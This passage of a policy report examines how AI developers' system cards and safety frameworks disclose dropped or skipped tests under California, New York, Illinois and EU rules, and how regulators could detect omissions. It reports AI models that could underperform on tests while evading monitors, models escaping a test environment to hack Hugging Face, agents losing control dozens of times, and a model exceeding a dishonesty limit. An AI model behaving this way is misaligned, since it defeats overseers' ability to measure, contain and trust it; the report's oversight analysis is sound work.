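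Meta's framework covers chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and xAI's covers malicious use and loss of control. Neither has a separate category for manipulation. This coverage probably satisfies California law, but xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, so it needs to assess manipulation whether or not its California framework mentions it.

### Which document is the legal report

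It isn't always clear which document a developer relies on to meet the law. OpenAI equates its Model Report with the transparency report, even though the Model Report is confidential and the transparency report must be public. The most likely explanation is that its system cards, in which it "also" publishes details of its assessments, serve as the public version. If so, an attorney general checking whether OpenAI had summarised its assessments would start with the system card.

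Meta's preparedness reports seem meant to serve the same purpose. The company promises to explain any redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk, which closely follows the state laws' rule. Its timing is looser, though, because it promises to publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", while the state laws require the transparency report by the time of deployment.

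### Tests that developers dropped

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI disclosed that it had dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Earlier system cards had included the tests, called "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". OpenAI wrote that it had retired them "because they are saturated by recent models", meaning that recent models score close to the maximum.

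This omission is minor and has a good explanation. A saturated test can no longer show that one model is better than another, but it can still show that a new model has become worse, which is a reason to keep running it if it is cheap. OpenAI kept other tests of the same risk. On the one for attacks hidden in outside material, the model's defences succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, which cut failures to about one-eighteenth of their previous rate. On the test of users trying to override higher-priority instructions, the new model reached 99.99%, so OpenAI may soon have the same reason to retire that test.

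A sentence like OpenAI's is easy to write and gives readers most of what they need, namely which test the developer dropped and why. Neither California nor the Code clearly required it. This kind of omission is also easy to admit, because the reason is that the developer's models are doing well. Dropping a biology study for lack of time would be much more awkward to explain, so a note about saturated tests is only weak evidence that a developer would disclose that kind of omission.

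The card's change log also lists changes that later readers would not otherwise know about. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. It had already removed a chart comparing models on another measure, "to reduce confusion". It also revised some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

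OpenAI also used the log to qualify its alignment results, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That warning applies to any clean result, but particularly to GPT-6 Astra's, because the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors. OpenAI stresses that it produced this behaviour on purpose and that the model breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a full list of completed tests is less reassuring if a model can hide an ability.

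### Results from earlier versions

Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 shows how hard it can be to tell which tests a developer repeated. Meta says it retested the model for chemical and biological risks using the assessments from its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covered version 1.0. But it also refers readers to the older report for "additional high-risk bottleneck evaluations run for Muse Spark 1.0". That sentence does not make clear whether Meta reran these evaluations, which test the steps that are hardest for an attacker, on version 1.1.

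The scores that Meta did update show the risk of reusing old results. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, version 1.0 solved 65.4% of the challenges and version 1.1 solved 92.9%, so reusing the old score would have badly understated the new model's abilities. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the score rose only from 88.4% to 89.0%, so reusing it would have made little difference. Meta couldn't be sure which old score was safe to reuse until it had repeated both tests.

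Meta also discloses that its main table of dangerous-capability scores is a "subset" of its key tests, and that it left out results for Anthropic's Claude on some benchmarks because Claude refused too many of the questions. It reports whether each result came from the model alone, the model with all its safeguards, or a version that Meta had not trained to refuse. Results from that last version are the most useful for judging what an attacker might achieve after getting past the safeguards.

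Meta removes refusals and occasional errors before it calculates scores. A model that refuses 30 of 100 dangerous tasks and completes 35 of the other 70 would therefore score 50% rather than 35%. Removing refusals is the cautious choice for a test of dangerous abilities, since an attacker might find a way around them. Removing errors is harder for outsiders to judge because it depends on what Meta counts as an error.

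In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI compares the new model with earlier ones, whose scores may come from later versions than those it first released. This makes the comparison more current, but readers can't simply check the scores against an old system card, because a difference might reflect a change to the model, a change to the test or a mistake.

Developers publish separate documents for some updates. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that has several agents work together on each answer, and Meta concluded that the risk thresholds were the same as for the ordinary model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Many of its headings match those in the September card, so a reader can compare the two lists and see that the addendum has a new entry called MentalHealthBench. A reader could spot a deletion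 just as easily, as long as the developer kept the old card online and didn't rename the tests.

But comparing lists of tests works only if the same tests remain informative. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the October announcement of the company's most capable models, reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than would be expected of an older model with the same scores on familiar ones. The finding concerns general ability, not dangerous ability in particular, but it suggests that a developer could repeat last year's tests faithfully and still miss part of what a stronger model can do.

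### How much testing took place

In a public report, a test that stopped early is harder to spot than one the developer says it dropped. Some of OpenAI's results do show how much effort went into testing. In one test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse), automated attackers can adjust their approach over several turns, and OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts grows. For other jailbreak tests, it gives 95% confidence intervals, which are wider for smaller samples. Meta gives sample sizes and confidence intervals in an appendix.

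In the ten-test case, the public could learn from figures like these how little 100 hacking runs can rule out, but not that the team had planned 400.

### What outside testers add

Developers' reports now name several outside testers. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* includes alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute also tested how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested the model's resistance to prompt injection. Meta also lists a test by Gray Swan.

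An outside tester's own report can reveal more than a developer's document that only names the tester. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release on 17 November. SecureBio received several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the outer layer of filters rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused them throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request.

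This is a good outcome, but also the kind of result a developer could easily leave out. A developer that summarized only the released product could truthfully report that the model refused every request in the test, without disclosing that one layer of protection had been nearly absent a few weeks earlier or that an outsider had found the problem.

SecureBio also published its dates. It got access on 26 October, received launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. That is 15 weekdays in total, six of them with the launch candidates. This is shorter than the Code's guideline of 20 business days, but it doesn't show a breach, and SecureBio was testing for a single kind of risk. Outsiders can use the dates to ask whether the testing was rushed, which they couldn't do from the tester's name alone.

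The table sets out what OpenAI and Meta disclosed in two of their 2026 reports.

| What readers can learn | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September) | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas tested | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, alignment, monitoring, dangerous capabilities | Chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, loss of control, resistance to attack, behaviour |
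| Tests dropped or left to an older report | Two prompt-injection tests, dropped as saturated | Extra "bottleneck" tests, described in the report on version 1.0 |
| Problems with results | HealthBench scores corrected after a set-up error | Some comparisons with Claude missing because it refused too often |
| Older models' scores | May come from versions updated since launch | Taken from the version 1.0 report where available |
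| Outside testers named | Gray Swan, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Gray Swan |

Before SB 53 applied, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model presented a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. xAI reused its standard refusal test from the previous model's card, which made the two models easier to compare. Because model reports with test results existed before the law required them, a detailed report from 2026 doesn't prove that the law made the developer write it.

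### Independent reviews

Outside reviewers have been fairly critical of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, concluded that they "have weak teeth". In its July index, the institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

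xAI's framework sets two numerical limits, one of them very loose, while OpenAI's tiers and Google's capability levels have no numbers. Meta gives its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk the power to approve a release or demand more tests. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a separate analysis, judged the April version an improvement overall but called its governance section thin and found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

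These reviews mostly assess what developers have promised, and a developer with a strong framework can still skip a test. The 2025 review that CSET cited came closer to measuring test coverage, but it is only a baseline for later studies of whether the laws have changed what developers report.

Reviewers of individual system cards also have to choose what to read closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed OpenAI's November card within four days of its release and deliberately skipped material that looked as expected. This is a sensible way to read a very long document quickly, but a missing test produces no surprising result, so a reader would probably notice it only by checking the card against a list made beforehand.

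Outsiders can make such a list from a developer's previous reports, the tests named in its framework and the accounts of outside testers. They can't use the fullest source, the confidential Model Report. They also can't list a test that a developer planned but never ran or mentioned, such as the uplift study in the ten-test case.

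## Complaints and investigations over missing assessments

Anyone can compare a developer's framework with its system cards and complain if the two don't match. The Midas Project, a nonprofit and self-described AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026 and again in September. The February complaint was mainly about safeguards. The September complaint was closer to one about reporting, because it concerned risk assessments that seemed to be missing from OpenAI's system cards. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, mainly over how the company ran its tests rather than how it reported them.

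### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). At this level, the framework calls for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

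OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the safety report that it was activating the safeguards that went with the high rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher adds that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the framework's wording unambiguous, as did Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy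 group Encode. Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

Calvin's point about updating matters because SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. OpenAI had nothing to update if "in conjunction with" only explained what the framework already meant. But if the phrase removed a safeguard the framework had required, a few lines in a safety report were probably not enough to comply.

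The dispute was mostly about safeguards, since OpenAI had published both the high rating and its reason for not applying the safeguards. But that reason depended on test results. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

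Proxy tests can leave a lot of doubt. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and the tests would miss that ability 30% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate only to about 23%. OpenAI says in its newer framework that it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because of such doubt. In February, it seems to have accepted less certainty about autonomy, although it could answer that its experts had ruled the ability out.

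The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The reply doesn't show whether the office investigated the complaint or rejected it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident involved newer models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, but it makes OpenAI's February defence hard to apply to the newer ones. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether those models had reached "critical", the framework's highest level, but it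 promised to publish a technical report after its review.

The February complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. Since May, that document has been the Frontier Governance Framework, and in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. A complaint about the same safeguards today would therefore have to be based on the newer document, in which OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations".

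### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

After publishing the new framework, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It assigned none of them a risk tier in any of the framework's four categories, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026, apparently once for each release. It particularly criticized the lack of a loss-of-control assessment, given that OpenAI's models had escaped its control in July.

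OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer framework describes how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had likewise announced in May that the new framework applied "relevant parts" of the older approach to its regulatory obligations.

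OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. Its "critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability closely matches Tier 3, so the missing cyber tier is largely a difference in labeling. Both frameworks cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so Forlini slightly overstated the gap in reporting that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories.

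The omission is more serious for loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. The closest category is AI self-improvement, but in its newer framework OpenAI treats self-improvement as one possible cause of loss of control, along with deception and misaligned goals. A model could be good at evading its monitors even if it is poor at AI research.

The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework uses the state laws' much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet the legal definition but not the older one, so a reassuring result under the older framework doesn't necessarily rule out the risks that the law covers. This doesn't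 mean that OpenAI ignores such attacks, since it notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its approach after the complaint. Its later corrections to the GPT-6 Astra system card dealt with other matters, such as health scores, and its November card for GPT-6.2 still uses the Preparedness Framework's categories.

### Whether OpenAI had to assign or publish tiers

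OpenAI writes in its framework that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", so it can decide that a tier isn't appropriate. Forlini described this more strongly, as a promise to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI also couldn't have assigned a tier for harmful manipulation, because it hasn't defined any. That part of the complaint therefore fails under the framework's own terms, although a reader could fairly object that the framework lists a risk without providing a way to rate it.

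Other passages are firmer. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. It also promises to test every covered model before deployment for signs that the model has reached a new tier. Doing either would seem to require at least a rough view of the model's current tier.

But forming a view is different from publishing it. The part of the framework that sets out the tiers contains no promise to publish them, and SB 53 doesn't mention tiers in its rules for transparency reports. The table gives the most plausible reading of each relevant provision.

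| Provision | Must OpenAI assign a tier? | Must OpenAI publish the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Only where it judges that a tier is suitable | No |
| Framework: reviews tiers before accepting a risk | Probably, except for manipulation | No |
| Framework: publishes details of its assessments when a model launches | No | Perhaps, if the tier counts as a detail |
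| SB 53: developers must follow their frameworks | Only if the framework requires it | Only if the framework requires it |
| SB 53: developers must summarise their assessments and the results | No | Arguably, if the assessment ended in a tier |

The last row is the Midas Project's best argument for publication. If OpenAI's staff concluded that GPT-6 Astra was at Tier 2 for loss of control, that was surely the main result of the assessment, and a summary that left it out would be a poor one. OpenAI could answer that the law lets developers choose the form of the summary, and that a description of the model's behaviour is more useful to readers than a number. Both positions are reasonable, and SB 53 doesn't define "summary" precisely enough to settle the matter.

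The complaint about loss of control is stronger because it doesn't depend on tiers. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If it did so for GPT-6 Astra, it conducted an assessment under its framework, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it did not, it appears to have departed from its framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

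OpenAI's best defence is that it published the summary under other headings. The alignment and monitoring tests in the GPT-6 Astra card measure much of what the loss-of-control tiers describe, such as deception and the ability to avoid detection. SB 53 doesn't require any particular heading. Still, test results aren't quite an assessment of risk. A reader would also want OpenAI's conclusion about how likely the model is to escape control and how much harm it could do.

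The public can't tell whether OpenAI made the estimate and left it out, or never made it. OpenAI says in the framework that it documents why it considers each model's risks acceptable. An investigator who obtained that documentation for GPT-6 Astra could probably settle most of this dispute quickly.

### Complaints about Google, xAI and Anthropic

Gallagher also describes complaints about three other developers. The article presents the Midas Project's own findings, so it is one side's account, but it includes some of the companies' replies.

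The Google complaint concerns an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for the Gemini 3 model. The new version, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

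A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that for seven days Google had pointed users to an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

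The inference is plausible but not proven. The benchmark comparison is also not quite fair, because it compares a special reasoning mode with the ordinary model, and the mode itself may account for some of the gain. But whichever model was used, if the further evaluations mentioned in Google's second answer took place, Google had results it could have published with the update. The public learned of them only because someone asked twice. If the updated model was new or substantially modified, SB 53 required a transparency report at launch, not a week later.

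xAI's case is simpler. In August 2025, the company published an earlier version of its framework, which already had the 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

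SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so xAI couldn't have broken it. The case shows that a promise is much easier to check when it includes a number. The Midas Project could compare 71.9% with 50% because xAI had published both figures. If xAI had never run MASK on the coding model, or had kept the score private, outsiders would have had much less to complain about. A developer can therefore attract more criticism for publishing a bad result than for not publishing one.

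Gallagher argues that Anthropic met SB 53 with a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines risk tiers but commits the company to no particular safeguards at each one. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 the company dropped that policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little. OpenAI also has separate legal and voluntary frameworks, and the September dispute was over whether assessments under one can satisfy the other.

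Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The same pressure could affect which tests a developer runs, since skipping a test avoids a result that might show a model has crossed a threshold.

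One reason to leave developers this much freedom is that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, as argued by Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a critic of stricter rules. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but would have an independent expert body write them, much as accountants follow rules that the companies they audit didn't write. That body could also define which tests a developer should normally run, so that outsiders could use the list to spot any that were left out.

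### The California Attorney General's investigation

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), gives the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, and adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

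Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the subpoena as a demand for more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. A request that broad might well bring in test records, and officials could find in them an assessment that OpenAI hadn't published. But the investigation's stated subject doesn't include missing risk tiers or system cards, so such a finding would be a by-product.

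The phrase "California laws" is broad enough to include SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists the laws Bonta was watching, which cover consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The list omits SB 53, but it is a second-hand summary of a Politico story and may be incomplete. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta said on 30 September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

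The investigation became a lawsuit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance. SB 53 is not listed there, but a breach of it could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets prosecutors base a claim on a breach of another statute.

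Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. These last two allegations resemble SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its requirement that developers follow their frameworks, but they concern how securely OpenAI ran its tests. Bonta's main complaint would apply even to a developer that ran every planned test and published all the results, if the testing environment was badly secured.

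In the complaint, Bonta objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, but the EU Code treats access to a model without most of its safeguards as a proper way to find out what it can do. A cautious developer might respond to the lawsuit by running fewer such tests, which would leave regulators knowing less. It would be better to run them in a more secure environment, which appears to be what Bonta wants.

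The part of the complaint closest to reporting duties concerns OpenAI's own record of incidents. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Its answers to the subpoenas allegedly consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

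If the figure of 80 is right, the September complaint looks more serious, because a loss-of-control assessment should take into account repeated losses of control during testing. But the figure doesn't show which models were involved, how serious most of the incidents were, or how many OpenAI had already described publicly, so it can't prove that any particular system card was incomplete.

OpenAI denied being uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

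The case is at an early stage. On 22 November, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He is asking the court for civil penalties and an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its tests. The injunction would not necessarily change what the company puts in a system card.

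Other legal actions have a similar focus. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena in August over OpenAI's oversight and safeguards in the Hugging Face incident. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, also under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with incidents in which AI agents acted without human control rather than with missing test reports. It is easier to persuade a court or the public that a hacked company was harmed than that an omission from a system card harmed its readers.

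### Action under EU law

It is unclear whether the AI Office has taken action over any specific model. Its enforcement powers began after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, and a month before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

If the September complaint were made in the EU, OpenAI couldn't argue, as it might in California, that a brief public summary of its loss-of-control results was enough, because it has signed the Code. But the Model Report is confidential, so OpenAI may already have given the AI Office the assessments that the Midas Project couldn't find. The Midas Project based its complaint on public documents and couldn't check this.

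## How regulators could detect a skipped test, and the penalties

An outside group such as the Midas Project can examine only published documents. How much further regulators can go depends on their legal powers and staffing. In the ten-test case, they would look for a hacking test that stopped after 100 of its 400 runs, an uplift study that never began, and an outside test that the developer never arranged. Only the missing outside test would reliably show up in the developer's reports.

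### Comparing the report with the framework

The easiest way to detect a skipped test is to compare the tests promised in a developer's framework with those in its report, which any reader can do. California's attorney general has been able to act on a mismatch since 1 January 2026, and New York's will be able to from 1 January 2027. The AI Office can make the same comparison with fuller documents.

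Illinois has made the comparison easier to automate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, mostly follows California's law but also requires developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". An official could write a short program to flag every report that names no outside evaluator, or every risk that a developer covered for one model but left out for the next.

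This method detects only broken promises, so it would miss the skipped uplift study if the developer's framework included just a promise of "appropriate evaluations". It would probably miss the shortened hacking test too.

### Asking for records

The strongest power to demand records belongs to the Commission, which has had it since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it alongside powers to test models and order corrective measures. Lawfare explained that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office require a provider to hand over technical documentation, Model Reports and other compliance materials, and that the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. Refusing to answer is also punishable on its own, according to The Next Web, so the Commission doesn't first have to prove that the developer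 broke a rule about testing.

This power partly makes up for the lack of a clear duty in the Code to report omissions. An official could ask which evaluations the developer's staff planned for a model, which they finished, and why they stopped the others. The developer in the ten-test case might have left the uplift study out of its Model Report in good faith, but it could not honestly leave it out of its answer to those questions. A request for "all evaluation results" would work much less well, because it would cover the seven finished tests and the 100 hacking runs but not the study.

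The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dated them to 1 September and reported that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. Because it wrote to so many companies, the AI Office probably asked for standard documents rather than one company's abandoned test plans. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

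The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing before requesting access to a model. This may be the best available substitute for the interviews that the Code's drafters dropped, though a provider might prefer to send its lawyers rather than its testers.

The office has few people for this work. Soares reported in July that it had 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. That is roughly one compliance official for each company that received a request, and those officials also handle other parts of the Act. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that Lawfare cited, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

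Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That makes sense for skipped tests in particular, because officials have to read test plans and logs closely to find them, which is feasible for ten companies but hardly for 30.

California's officials are less able to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries on internal use, has no clear power to make companies do anything, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI, but LawAI found no clear mandate for him to intervene where nobody has broken the law. He might therefore do nothing about a tip that a developer had dropped a test it never promised to run. SB 53 also doesn't require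 developers to keep their test logs, so a developer could delete them before a subpoena arrived.

From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must name a contact person to receive the office's inquiries. But the Act doesn't expressly require the developer to answer them, and it gives neither the office nor the attorney general an express right to inspect test records. The attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation.

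The office could try to fill this gap with a rule about test coverage. The law firm Davis Polk notes that any such rule would have to go through public notice and comment, so one is unlikely to be in force by the March 2027 release in the ten-test case. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report, which can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. If it collected lists of dropped tests, it could tell the public how often companies drop tests without naming them.

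### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to Lawfare, it can use this power when a provider's information is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of experts that advises the office, issues an alert about a systemic risk. The office can request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. Neither California's law nor New York's expressly gives an authority such a power. An American official could still use a released model as a customer, but would not get the version without safeguards.

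A regulator's own tests can show what a model can do, but not which tests its developer ran. If the AI Office found a dangerous ability that the Model Report had missed, it would have a strong reason to ask for the developer's test plans. Finding no such ability would not reveal whether the developer had skipped a test.

Some gaps are also much easier to fill than others. The AI Office could complete the hacking test by making the 300 missing runs. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, those runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Repeating the uplift study would mean recruiting volunteers and supervising them for weeks, which a team of 38 would rarely have the staff to do. Some tests may be impossible to repeat, such as those run on an early copy of a model that the developer has since deleted.

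### Hearing from staff and outside testers

The people who know that a test was cancelled are those who were going to run it, and California protects some of them. An employer there may not retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to a government agency if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the breach occurred. Breaches include departing from a framework and publishing a misleading statement about compliance with it.

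"Covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are further protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide.

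These rules work poorly for skipped tests. For example, a biologist on the safety team might learn that managers have dropped the uplift study. If the framework promised the study, the biologist can report a breach. If it promised only "appropriate evaluations", there may be no breach, and the biologist would need reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger. The biologist could be certain that the study was dropped and still have no evidence of such a danger, because the study was supposed to find out whether it exists.

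SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although frontier companies often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations, according to LawAI. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised this and other late changes for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. The law also does not expressly protect employees who go to the press.

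The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent. Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can sue for an injunction and recover their legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. That could help a tester who thinks the board doesn't know about a dropped study. But LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people can use the channel.

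California's AI law includes whistleblower rules, while the RAISE Act, as Davis Polk observed, has none. But according to LawAI, New York's general employment law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of danger to public health as well as reports of lawbreaking. A contractor hired to run the uplift study might therefore have more protection in New York than in California.

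The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers and a complaint form for the general public, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Staff in San Francisco could presumably use the channel, but EU law might do little to stop an American employer from dismissing them afterwards.

The AI Office probably needs such tips. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. If the EU learned of a serious incident that way, it is unlikely to hear about a cancelled study unless someone reports it.

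### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York both considered requiring them but dropped the idea. In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

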